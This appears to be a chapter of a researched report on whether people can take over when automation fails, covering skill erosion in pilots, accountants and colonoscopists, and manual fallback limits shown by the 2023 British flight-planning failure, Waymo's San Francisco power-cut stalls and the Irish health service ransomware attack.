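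The average takeover time is a poor guide to how much time drivers need, because slow takeovers cause the harm. Suppose drivers in some situation need a median of 5 seconds to bring the car under control, and the logarithms of their times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The share who need more than *A* seconds is then 1 − Φ(ln(*A*/5)/0.5), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

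| Warning (seconds) | Drivers who need longer |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50% |
| 7 | 25% |
| 10 | 8.3% |
| 15 | 1.4% |
| 20 | 0.3% |

These figures are invented, but they show how a 7-second warning can seem generous and still be too short for a quarter of drivers. Even with a 15-second warning, about 14,000 in every million takeovers would be late. If the warning were only as long as the median takeover time, half the drivers would be late, though not every late takeover ends in a crash.

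Bainbridge suggested that operators could sometimes "buy time" with manual responses practised so often that they take little thought. For example, when airspeed readings are unreliable, a pilot can apply the prescribed nose angle and thrust before finding out why. To keep such a response ready, operators need frequent practice on a realistic simulator, and designers have to know that it covers every kind of failure they expect. If a failure requires more actions than a person can manage in time, she advised automating some and leaving the rest to a highly practised operator.

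A safety plan should not rely on an operator to handle a failure that will cause harm before they can understand what is happening, however well trained they are. Such failures need the automatic response that Bainbridge recommended.

The comparison also needs repeating as a system improves. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, describes an "automation conundrum": as automation becomes more capable and reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to know what they need to know and to be able to take over. If a carmaker halves its system's failures, each takeover may therefore take longer than it did in the original tests.

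Designers can sometimes give operators more time by having the system ask for help earlier. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of ships that sail with little or no crew, and identifies handovers and emergencies as the points where operators' unsafe actions are concentrated. Some operators on shore follow the ship's navigation and decide for themselves whether to step in. Others stay on standby until the ship requests help, so they know less about the situation when they start and should get the request sooner. For example, a ship can call the operator half an hour before it reaches a crowded strait, which leaves time to study the traffic.

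## How skills fade while the machine does the work

Skill erosion is the loss of knowledge or ability through lack of use, or the failure to acquire it at all. Someone who is only out of the loop can often catch up by reading the displays, but someone whose skill has eroded may read them correctly and still not know what to do. Even with half an hour to study the traffic, an operator on shore needs to know how to take a ship through a crowded strait.

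Losing a skill is often harmless. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of manual gear-shifting, which drivers don't need if their cars have automatic transmissions. The loss becomes a problem when people remain responsible for work they no longer understand.

### Forgetting, never learning and giving up

An accountant who used to calculate depreciation by hand may forget how after years of leaving it to software. A colleague who joined after the software arrived may never have learned. Another may still know how but have grown used to instant answers and give up sooner than before.

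A company whose staff get stuck when the automation is switched off needs to know why, because the remedy depends on the cause. A refresher may bring back a forgotten skill, a newcomer who never learned the skill needs teaching from the beginning, and someone who gives up early may only need a stronger reason to carry on.

Over long periods, staff turnover can remove a skill from a department even if nobody who learned it ever forgets it. Suppose a tenth of the staff leave each year, regardless of how long they have been there, and the company replaces them. Seven years after the company automates a task, 0.9^7, or 48%, of the original staff remain, so 52% of the department have never done the task by hand in that job. After 20 years, 88% have never done it.

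### What airline pilots remember

Airline pilots are a good group for studying how skills fade, because they learn to fly by hand before they rely on automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler, 2014) describes a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew routine and unusual scenarios with varying amounts of automation. The researchers graded their flying and asked what they were thinking about as they flew.

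Most of the pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, or recognising that an instrument had failed. Their performance on these tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying.

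Bainbridge worried that an operator who had only been monitoring would handle the controls clumsily. These pilots mostly handled them well, but smooth flying doesn't ensure that a pilot is heading in the right direction.

The study included only sixteen pilots and had no record of how well they did these tasks before they began using automation, so some may never have been good at them. It is also unclear whether mind-wandering weakened their navigation, or whether pilots who found navigation hard to follow were more likely to let their minds wander.

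### An accounting firm without its software

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues came across a case of skill erosion by accident. In November 2016 they were interviewing staff at a Northern European accounting firm about automation in general when three experienced accountants mentioned that they were struggling to do fixed-asset accounting without a program the firm had withdrawn. The researchers kept returning to the subject until 2020 and held 25 interviews with 16 people. Thirteen worked at the firm, two at the company that made the program and one at a national association of accounting firms. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) is their earlier account, based on 18 of the interviews.

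Fixed assets are things a company uses for years, such as machinery, cars and buildings. The company spreads their cost over those years in its accounts, which is called depreciation. In Finland, where the firm is based, a company may depreciate an asset by one amount in its accounts and another for tax, and somebody has to keep track of the difference.

Suppose a company buys a machine for €100,000 and writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts, but for tax it writes off a quarter of the remaining value each year. The tax write-off is €25,000 in the first year and €18,750 in the second. After two years, the total is €20,000 in the accounts and €43,750 for tax, a difference of €23,750 on one machine. If nobody records these differences as they arise, they become hard to trace later.

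The program did almost all of this. An accountant entered the price of each asset and the depreciation method, and the program calculated both sets of figures and produced a report that looked just like the tax office's own form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask, which one accountant recalled just copying and pasting.

In 2015, managers decided to run the whole company on one accounting system, which had no special functions for fixed assets. The accountants asked for some but could not say exactly what they needed, because they did not know everything the old program had been doing. According to one of them, the firm left out a "luxury feature" without realising that it recorded the depreciation differences.

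Some months later, the tax agency and the firm's clients began to ask why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. The firm had to pay consultants from the program's maker to trace the missing amounts and correct the tax reports.

Neither of the two accountants at the centre of the 2018 paper could do the work by hand. One had done it that way before the program arrived but had since forgotten how. The other had not done the work before, so she had never learned to do it manually. She said people don't really get to the bottom of the basics "when you already have it automated".

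### Why nobody noticed

While the program was running, the accountants had no reason to suspect a problem, because its reports were correct and the tax office rarely queried them. The program could explain its calculations, but they seldom opened that function. When the law changed, the maker updated the program, so training sessions on the new rules seemed more relevant to the software than to the accountants. One accountant often stopped listening, since everything was already "thought out behind the software".

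As a precaution, managers had appointed one accountant as the program's "key user", who attended outside courses and passed on what they had learned. But the firm only encouraged the others to attend courses, and never tested whether they could still do the work. The key user disliked the decision to withdraw the program and left soon afterwards. The head of the unit, who knew fixed-asset accounting well, later asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, and was surprised to hear that they came from the program's report.

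Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill with four feedback loops. Two make the work easier, one gradually and one immediately, and the other two reduce people's skill.

| Loop | How it works |
|---|---|
| Practice | The work is hard, so accountants do it attentively. They gradually get better, and it becomes easier. |
| Reliance | The work is hard, so accountants leave it to the program. It becomes easier at once. |
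| Individual erosion | Accountants rely on the program, become complacent and engage less with the work. They lose skill, so the work becomes harder to do without the program. |
| Organisational erosion | The program improves the firm's results, so managers become complacent and do less to maintain skills. Accountants then engage less and lose skill. |

The researchers use "engagement" to mean following what the program is doing, keeping up with the rules and checking the results. They suggest managers watch for a decline in these activities, because skill is hard to measure. An accountant who can't explain where a figure came from has probably stopped doing at least one of them.

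When an accountant loses skill by relying on a program, the loss stays hidden for as long as the program works. It doesn't make the daily work any harder, so nothing prompts the accountant to practise. The accountant will struggle only if the program goes away and the work has to be done by hand.

The loops are a plausible explanation, but the researchers built them from the same interviews they were trying to explain, so the case can't also serve as a test. They did show the model to professional accountants, who found it understandable and useful. Their response makes the model more credible, although people can recognise events from their own work without knowing what caused them.

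### Learning the work again

The accountants began by working backwards from the old program. They could still open its records for long-standing clients, and they copied its tax form into a spreadsheet to see how the figures fitted together. They also studied the regulations and the program's manual, asked colleagues in other departments, and worked through difficult cases as a group. The firm sent them on chamber of commerce courses, which were now compulsory, and had them write manuals so that the next person would not have to start from nothing.

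By the middle of 2017, about two years after the decision to replace the program, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. One said the whole process had become clearer and she no longer had to keep checking the instructions. Another was unhappy that she now spent most of her time on fixed assets, which had been a small part of her job.

The accountants' manager was frustrated that the firm had not bought an equivalent program, but thought the return to manual work might be good for them. He also said profit margins were so thin that automation was "the way to go". The firm later tried to automate some of the repetitive steps again while expecting its accountants to understand the rest.

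It is hard to say whether the firm should have maintained the skill all along. The program saved time for years, and neither paper compares that saving with the effort of relearning the skill. But the accountants were legally responsible for tax reports they could not have checked, which was a problem even while the program worked perfectly.

The evidence comes from one firm and depends on people's memories. Nobody tested the accountants' skills before, during or after the years of automation, and only four of those interviewed had experienced the loss themselves. Some of the trouble came from the new system, which lacked functions that even a skilled accountant would have wanted. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the firm had used the program for "over a decade", but the 2023 paper gives seven years, from 2008 to 2015. The case is therefore weak evidence of how quickly such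 a skill fades.

### Are doctors getting worse at finding polyps?

Unlike the accounting study, research in medicine has measured performance before and after automation. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps in the bowel. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Hospitals now use AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination.

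In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

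The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

Critics have offered other explanations. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, was concerned that the before and after groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. She also noted that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their looking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that detection may vary with the season.

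The most worrying alternative explanation, which comes from the study itself, is that doctors hurried because they had more examinations to do. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Without withdrawal times, nobody can tell whether the doctors hurried.

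Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% of those without AI a few months earlier, although this difference could be due to chance. If the AI was helping, the rate should have risen. Perhaps the new patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were rushing, or they had become less attentive even when the AI was on.

The number of adenomas doctors found per examination fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, close to the 21% drop in the detection rate. The fall in the number was not statistically significant, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the objection that a real loss of skill should have reduced it too. But the number of adenomas varies more from patient to patient, which makes a drop of the same size harder to distinguish from chance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change, but doctors find so few of these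 that the study could easily have missed a moderate decline.

The fall was also much larger among the five female doctors, whose rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 male doctors, whose rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, about 26 of them examined by the women. The researchers mention that high rates may simply have drifted back towards the average, as unusually good results often do.

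Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors seem unlikely to have forgotten how to find polyps. They were still doing nearly half their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in so short a time. They use this to rule out other causes, but it also makes forgetting hard to believe. Their suggestion that people become less motivated and less focused when AI is absent better fits a three-month fall.

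### Studies that found no lasting decline

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found a different result. They followed one centre from 2021 to 2023, after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change.

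This is reassuring, but the doctors could have improved over three years for other reasons, so AI could have held back their progress without causing a decline. The researchers also excluded about 70% of the patients who had colonoscopies during the study, and anyone examined by a novice. As in Poland, the doctors still got regular practice without AI, so the study doesn't show what happens to a doctor who uses it every time.

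The newest study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. Across 5,013 examinations, the researchers recorded how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
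|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but they were no better or worse after using it than before, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors hardly changed. Their true rate could still have fallen modestly, perhaps to around 23%, without showing in the results because of chance, though probably not as steeply as in Poland. Of the 13 doctors, six ended with lower rates, five with higher rates and two with about the same.

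Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may disappear after doctors stop using AI. This would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of ability, but nobody has tested it by following the same doctors both while they use AI on some days and after they stop.

The Norwegian study has weaknesses. Doctors judged the size of polyps by eye, and the measure leaves out the smallest ones. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. The inexperienced group was also still learning, and an average of 17 months passed between the first and last phases. Ordinary practice could therefore have masked some harm from AI.

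The experienced doctors may also have had little reason to become dependent on AI, since it didn't help them find more polyps. Zhou reports that AI produced no significant improvement in a trial at her own hospital either, and that the hospital stopped using it. If the doctors barely relied on AI, their results are weak evidence about what happens to people who rely on it completely.

### Taking AI away in an experiment

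Researchers can avoid some of these problems by deciding at random who gets AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the correct answers, while others worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how well they did.

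| Task | People analysed | Solved without AI: earlier AI users / others | Skipped: earlier AI users / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers dropped people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 earlier problems, a test that was easy to pass with an AI supplying the answers. This removed 26% of the people who had worked alone but only 3% of those with AI, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers used a test without AI to decide whom to keep. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

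Giving up explains only part of the poorer results. In each experiment, the gap in skipping was about half the gap in solving, so the AI users would still have done worse even if they had correctly solved every extra problem they skipped. They had also missed some practice, because the people working alone had just done a series of similar problems.

How people used the AI also seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the 77% for people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, and the few who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%. Having an assistant without using it is unlikely to improve anyone's skill with fractions, so these people were probably more capable or more determined to begin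 with.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to influence how much help people asked for by deducting points for it. Their 124 participants solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in the right order. They worked alone at first, then for 20 minutes with or without access to AI, then alone again. A solved puzzle earned one point. Each request for help revealed the correct position of one object and deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point.

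Everyone could get better at the puzzles with practice, so the study compared how much each group improved. People with no AI placed 1.95 more objects correctly per minute at the end than at the beginning. The improvement was 1.66 for those who had expensive help and 1.32 for those who had cheap help. These differences are in the expected direction, but the evidence for them is weak, because even the largest, between cheap help and none, passed only a lenient statistical test. The groups were equally accurate at the end, though people who had been offered cheap help took longer over each puzzle.

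The comparison between people who asked for help and people who didn't is less informative, because participants chose whether to ask, and those who struggle with puzzles have more reason to. Those who asked ended up placing 3.42 objects per minute, against 3.86 for the rest. Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent more of their time working unaided improved slightly more, whereas how often they asked for help made no difference. This comparison also depends on participants' choices, but it fits the result with hints, since in both cases people did better if they kept doing some of the thinking.

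Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect among programmers learning to use unfamiliar software. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, AI help could weaken the programmers' understanding of concepts and their ability to read code and find errors in it, but some ways of using AI kept them thinking and preserved what they learned. Finding errors is particularly important in a takeover, because a programmer whose AI assistant stops working may have to repair code that the assistant wrote.

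In the puzzle experiment, people who had used AI mostly learned less than they might have, rather than losing an ability they already had. These studies are therefore more relevant to a new employee who learns a job with AI from the first day than to an expert who stops practising. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which practising maths with GPT-4 made high-school students do worse when they worked without it, although a version designed as a tutor reduced some of the harm.

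An experiment in which people use AI for a few minutes cannot measure the effect of years without practice. Liu and colleagues ran experiments that took about a quarter of an hour, and tested people immediately after removing the AI. Someone who skips a fraction problem a minute after losing an AI assistant may solve it easily the next day, but an accountant who has not prepared a depreciation report for seven years may need months to relearn the work. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) concludes that no study has yet isolated how a change in practice affects people's later ability to detect problems unaided, or how long it takes to retrain them to the level they need.

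## Why the manual fallback cannot carry the load

People who have kept all their skills may still be unable to take over because there are too few of them for the work. A department that needed thirty clerks before automation may keep three to handle the cases the machine rejects. If the machine stops, those three may process every case correctly and still fall further behind each hour. They may also lose access to the customer records if these were stored on the machine.

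### How a backlog grows

Suppose an office receives 400 orders an hour. Its software can process 500 an hour, and its staff can process 60 by hand. When the software stops, the backlog grows by 340 orders an hour and reaches 1,360 after four hours.

Restarting the software doesn't clear the backlog of 1,360 orders at once, because new orders keep arriving. The software can process 500 orders an hour, but 400 new ones arrive in that time, which leaves capacity for 100 from the backlog. Clearing it takes 1,360 / 100 = 13.6 hours, or 3.4 hours for each hour of outage.

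In general, if work arrives at rate *a*, staff process it at rate *m* and the machine at rate *c*, an outage of *T* hours leaves a backlog of (*a* − *m*)*T*. The restored machine clears it in (*a* − *m*)*T* / (*c* − *a*) hours. The table shows what the office could gain by changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Orders waiting when the software restarts | Hours to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,360 | 13.6 |
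| Twice as many staff | 1,120 | 11.2 |
| Software that can process 600 an hour | 1,360 | 6.8 |
| An outage of two hours instead of four | 680 | 6.8 |
| Turning away half the orders during the outage | 560 | 5.6 |

Hiring more people helps least here. Spare machine capacity helps much more, but a company that wants to save money may see it as waste. If the software could process only 420 orders an hour, it would look almost as good on a normal day but would need 68 hours to recover.

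A backlog can do harm because staff don't know which orders are urgent, even when it isn't too large for them to handle the urgent ones. If only 40 of the 400 orders each hour are urgent, staff who can process 60 can handle them all on time, provided they can identify them. But if the software used to sort the orders, someone now has to open every one to find out which are urgent.

### The British flight-planning failure

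When the British flight-planning system failed on 28 August 2023, staff could work at less than a tenth of its speed. The system typically processed 700 to 800 flight plans an hour at busy times, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's review, and staff could enter about 60 an hour by hand. The control centre at Swanwick had only seven terminals for this because staff normally used them just to correct the few plans the system rejected. The centre at Prestwick also had terminals, but nobody there was trained to enter a full plan.

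When the software and its backup failed to handle one flight plan, both stopped all processing because they could not distinguish one faulty plan from many. NATS, the air traffic company, considered this the safest response. The reviewers thought the system should have set the bad plan aside and carried on.

The 2018 version of the software included a check that would have sent this plan to staff and kept processing the rest. NATS did not know about the check, and the supplier left it out when it rewrote the software in 2021. Had the check remained, a few minutes of manual work on one plan might have prevented the crisis.

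Another system held flight data for the next four hours, so controllers did not lose their information immediately. But the data went out of date as aircraft changed speed, height or route. Staff used most of their typing capacity to update data on flights already in the air, which left little for flights waiting to depart.

NATS therefore cut the traffic to what its staff could handle. It allowed 360 flights an hour into British airspace from 11:00, 60 from about 12:30, and 30 from 13:00. This kept people safe, and the reviewers heard of no safety incident directly caused by the failure. But the manual fallback did very little to get people to their destinations.

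The outage lasted nearly six hours, largely because the engineers took so long to reach the people who could solve the problem.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | The main system and its backup stop |
| 08:59 | The engineer on site tries restarting the software |
| 09:06 | NATS first contacts the system expert, who is on call at home |
| 11:47 | The system expert arrives |
| 11:53 | NATS contacts a design expert |
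| 12:39 | NATS and the manufacturer hold their first call |
| 12:58 | The manufacturer explains how to isolate the bad flight plan |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | The last flight restrictions end |

The system expert was not on site because it was a public holiday, and nobody could do a full restart remotely. Restarting could not have helped anyway, because the bad plan was still at the front of the queue.

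NATS spent four hours on the problem before contacting the manufacturer, which estimated that it then found the solution within 30 minutes. Calling sooner might have saved hours, though perhaps not all four, because the NATS engineers' earlier work helped the manufacturer rule out several causes.

The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. Some did not complete their journeys until the following weekend. Like the office with software that can process only 420 orders an hour, airlines had little spare capacity. It was a busy holiday and most seats were already sold, so few were left for people whose flights had been cancelled.

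NATS told the reviewers that it would need about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year, to do 80% of the system's work by hand in the seven busiest months. The reviewers put the total cost of the failure at roughly £75 million to £100 million. On those figures, the extra staff would pay for themselves only if they prevented the entire cost of a failure like this every seven to nine years.

They would also spend nearly all their time waiting for one. NATS expected so much manual entry to cause enough extra errors to be an unacceptable safety risk, and the reviewers agreed that the plan was not justified. NATS would need 102 more engineers to keep system experts on site at all hours, and it similarly worried that they might not stay expert because they would do little of the project work that builds expertise. The reviewers still wanted better on-site cover in busy periods.

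### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

A small staff can support many machines as long as few of them need help at once. Waymo depends on this for its self-driving taxis, which can request advice from remote staff. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited at junctions for a reply.

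In a fuller account to its regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. Requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

An example with invented numbers shows how a system with plenty of spare staff can fail like this. Suppose 70 staff each take a minute to answer a request, and 800 cars each drive for an hour between requests. The cars send about 13 requests a minute, so most of the staff have nothing to do. If the lights go out and each car needs an answer after every five minutes of driving, requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them.

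If no car had to queue, the 800 cars would now send 800 / 6 = 133 requests a minute, nearly twice what the staff can answer. At 70 answers a minute, each car gets one every 800 / 70 = 11.4 minutes, so it drives for 5 minutes and stands still for 6.4. With only 400 cars on the road, the rate would be 67 requests a minute, which the staff could just about manage, so parking half the fleet early would prevent most of the waiting.

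Some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, so staff might have to free one car before they could free the next. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut knocked out mobile phone networks. A car that loses its connection can't send a request for help.

Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, and more than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, described these as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but there were only 829 cars, so some must have stopped more than once. The total also includes stops caused by ordinary congestion. The roughly 63 cars that people had to retrieve are probably the more serious concern.

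Suspending the service did not clear the streets, since a car stuck at a junction still blocks traffic after rides stop. The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides.

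A second queue formed at Waymo's telephone hotline for emergency services. City dispatchers, who were also taking about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. An ambulance blocked by a Waymo car arrived 40 minutes late.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right, because the cars stopped and asked for help as Waymo had designed them to. Waymo says it set the rules for doing so early on and is now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. It had also had a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response.

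Since the power cut, Waymo has added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars ask for confirmation less often. This reduces the load on staff without hiring more of them. It also removes a human check when the streets are most chaotic, which matters more if staff often told cars to wait when they would otherwise have gone.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). California requires companies to give emergency crews a communication link with a 30-second response time, and to direct their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official message, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous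 Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The emergency response rules took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. A company can meet these time limits with very few staff on a quiet day, so only the next large emergency will test them properly.

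### Backups that fail with the system

Extra staff can't do much if their tools fail along with the automation. On 13 November 2026, the FAA halted all departures in the United States for more than four hours. Roda reports in *When nobody checks the work* that a contractor was replacing copper lines with fibre when a router started flooding other routers in the air traffic control system. The FAA's only backup communications ran on the same network.

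Microsoft's cloud office services had failed worldwide the day before and stayed down for about a day. Microsoft's early explanation is that a network upgrade introduced a fault that lay dormant until a later change exposed it. The company said AI agents were not involved. US officials did not link the FAA's failure to the AI-powered planning system the agency had expanded nationwide three days earlier. Officials have also ruled out a coordinated cyberattack, according to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026).

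Hanna and Muldowney write in *Why is Everything Breaking?* that the Microsoft failure left 430 million people unable to work for a whole day. That is probably an exaggeration, since someone with a telephone and a saved copy of a file could still do some work. But a company that keeps its emergency plan and its staff's phone numbers in cloud documents could lose access to both when it needs them.

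### Hospitals on paper

Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), lost its records and its usual means of communication on 14 May 2021. Early that morning, criminals set off ransomware in its network, and the HSE, which had about 4,000 sites, including 54 acute hospitals, switched off all its computer systems to contain the damage. The consultancy PwC reviewed the attack for the HSE's board.

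According to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), staff immediately lost access to patient records and to clinical, laboratory and payroll systems. Email and networked phones also stopped working. Staff switched to pen and paper, mobile phones, fax machines and face-to-face meetings. The Stack reported that at least 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services, including surgery and radiotherapy.

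When a hospital's computers are down, a doctor can still examine a patient and write the findings on paper. But the paper does not show last month's blood test or the allergy another hospital recorded, and somebody has to carry it to the next department. Each patient takes longer, so the same staff can treat fewer people. When the computers return, somebody also has to type in the notes.

The services that still relied on paper records coped best, according to The Irish Times' *Opening of email attachment led to HSE cyber attack, report finds*. Their staff already had the old notes and knew how to use them. Everyone else had to set up paper as a new system during an emergency. PwC praised staff at every level for going "above and beyond", but that effort is hard to keep up for months.

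The HSE also had no list of which clinical systems to restore first. The attackers released a decryption key on 20 May, and PwC thought recovery would have taken considerably longer without it. Even with the key, only about half of the HSE's 1,087 applications were working by 14 June, a month after the attack. The HSE took 130 days to restore service, compared with an average of 70 in the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022).

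US research suggests that attacks like this can kill patients. *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), by Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay, matched ransomware attacks on hospitals to insurance records from Medicare, the US programme that mainly covers older people. Hospitals treated roughly a fifth fewer patients in the first week of an attack. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths in hospital rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100.

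That is a large increase, but attacks on hospitals are fairly rare and few patients in the data died, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The study also can't separate the effect of losing records from that of other problems during an attack, such as broken equipment or exhausted staff.

When a hospital loses its computers, patients can also end up at nearby hospitals that still have theirs. Christian Dameff and colleagues studied two emergency departments in San Diego while a neighbouring hospital group was recovering from ransomware in 2021 (*Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, 2023). The number of patients rose by about 15%, and the number who left without being seen more than doubled. When a department is nearly full, a modest increase in arrivals can produce a much larger increase in waiting. A hospital that plans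 to send patients to its neighbours in an emergency needs to know how much spare capacity they have.

### What Norsk Hydro and Ukraine's grid operators had kept

Manual work has sometimes kept much of a company's production going. About a week after ransomware hit it in March 2019, Norsk Hydro announced that Extruded Solutions, its worst-affected business, was producing 70% to 80% of its normal output. One part of that business, Building Systems, was still almost at a standstill.

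Hydro did much better than the flight planners because most of its machinery still worked. It had lost the computers that showed people what to make and for whom, but in some plants, such as Lichtervelde, which had printed orders, people could supply that information themselves. Hydro could also rebuild its systems from a separate backup.

On 23 December 2015, attackers took remote control of computers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers, whose power the grid operators then had to restore. The attackers also damaged the equipment that let the control rooms communicate with substations. ICS-CERT, a US government team that investigated the attack, reported in 2016 that the attackers had also wiped some of the companies' computers.

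The companies restored power within hours by sending crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. This worked because the breakers still had manual controls, the crews knew how to use them, and the amount of work was manageable. Closing one breaker can reconnect thousands of homes, whereas a clerk who enters a flight plan deals with only one flight. If the crews had needed to visit every home, the work would have taken months.

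The companies restored the power without restoring the automation. Two months later, they still had limited control and had to manage the grid with less information and more people in the field. They could sustain this for a while, but a storm during those months could have required more crews than they had.

Hydro and the Ukrainian companies both had physical equipment that people could operate without the network, and enough people who knew how. Such advantages can exist without anyone having planned for an attack. The printouts at Lichtervelde were one manager's habit, and some Irish clinics had paper files because nobody had replaced them yet. An efficiency drive could quickly remove the printouts or the paper files, and nobody would notice until the next shutdown.

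## Switching off AI that others depend on

When the Irish health service switched off its computers to contain the 2021 ransomware attack, its hospitals had to treat patients without their records. Anyone who uses an emergency stop has to weigh the harm a system might do against the harm of being without it.

### When stopping is worth the cost

Suppose a system has a probability *p* of causing a loss *L* if it keeps running. Stopping it prevents that loss but causes another loss, *C*. Leaving it on causes an average loss of *pL*, so stopping it is better when *pL* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

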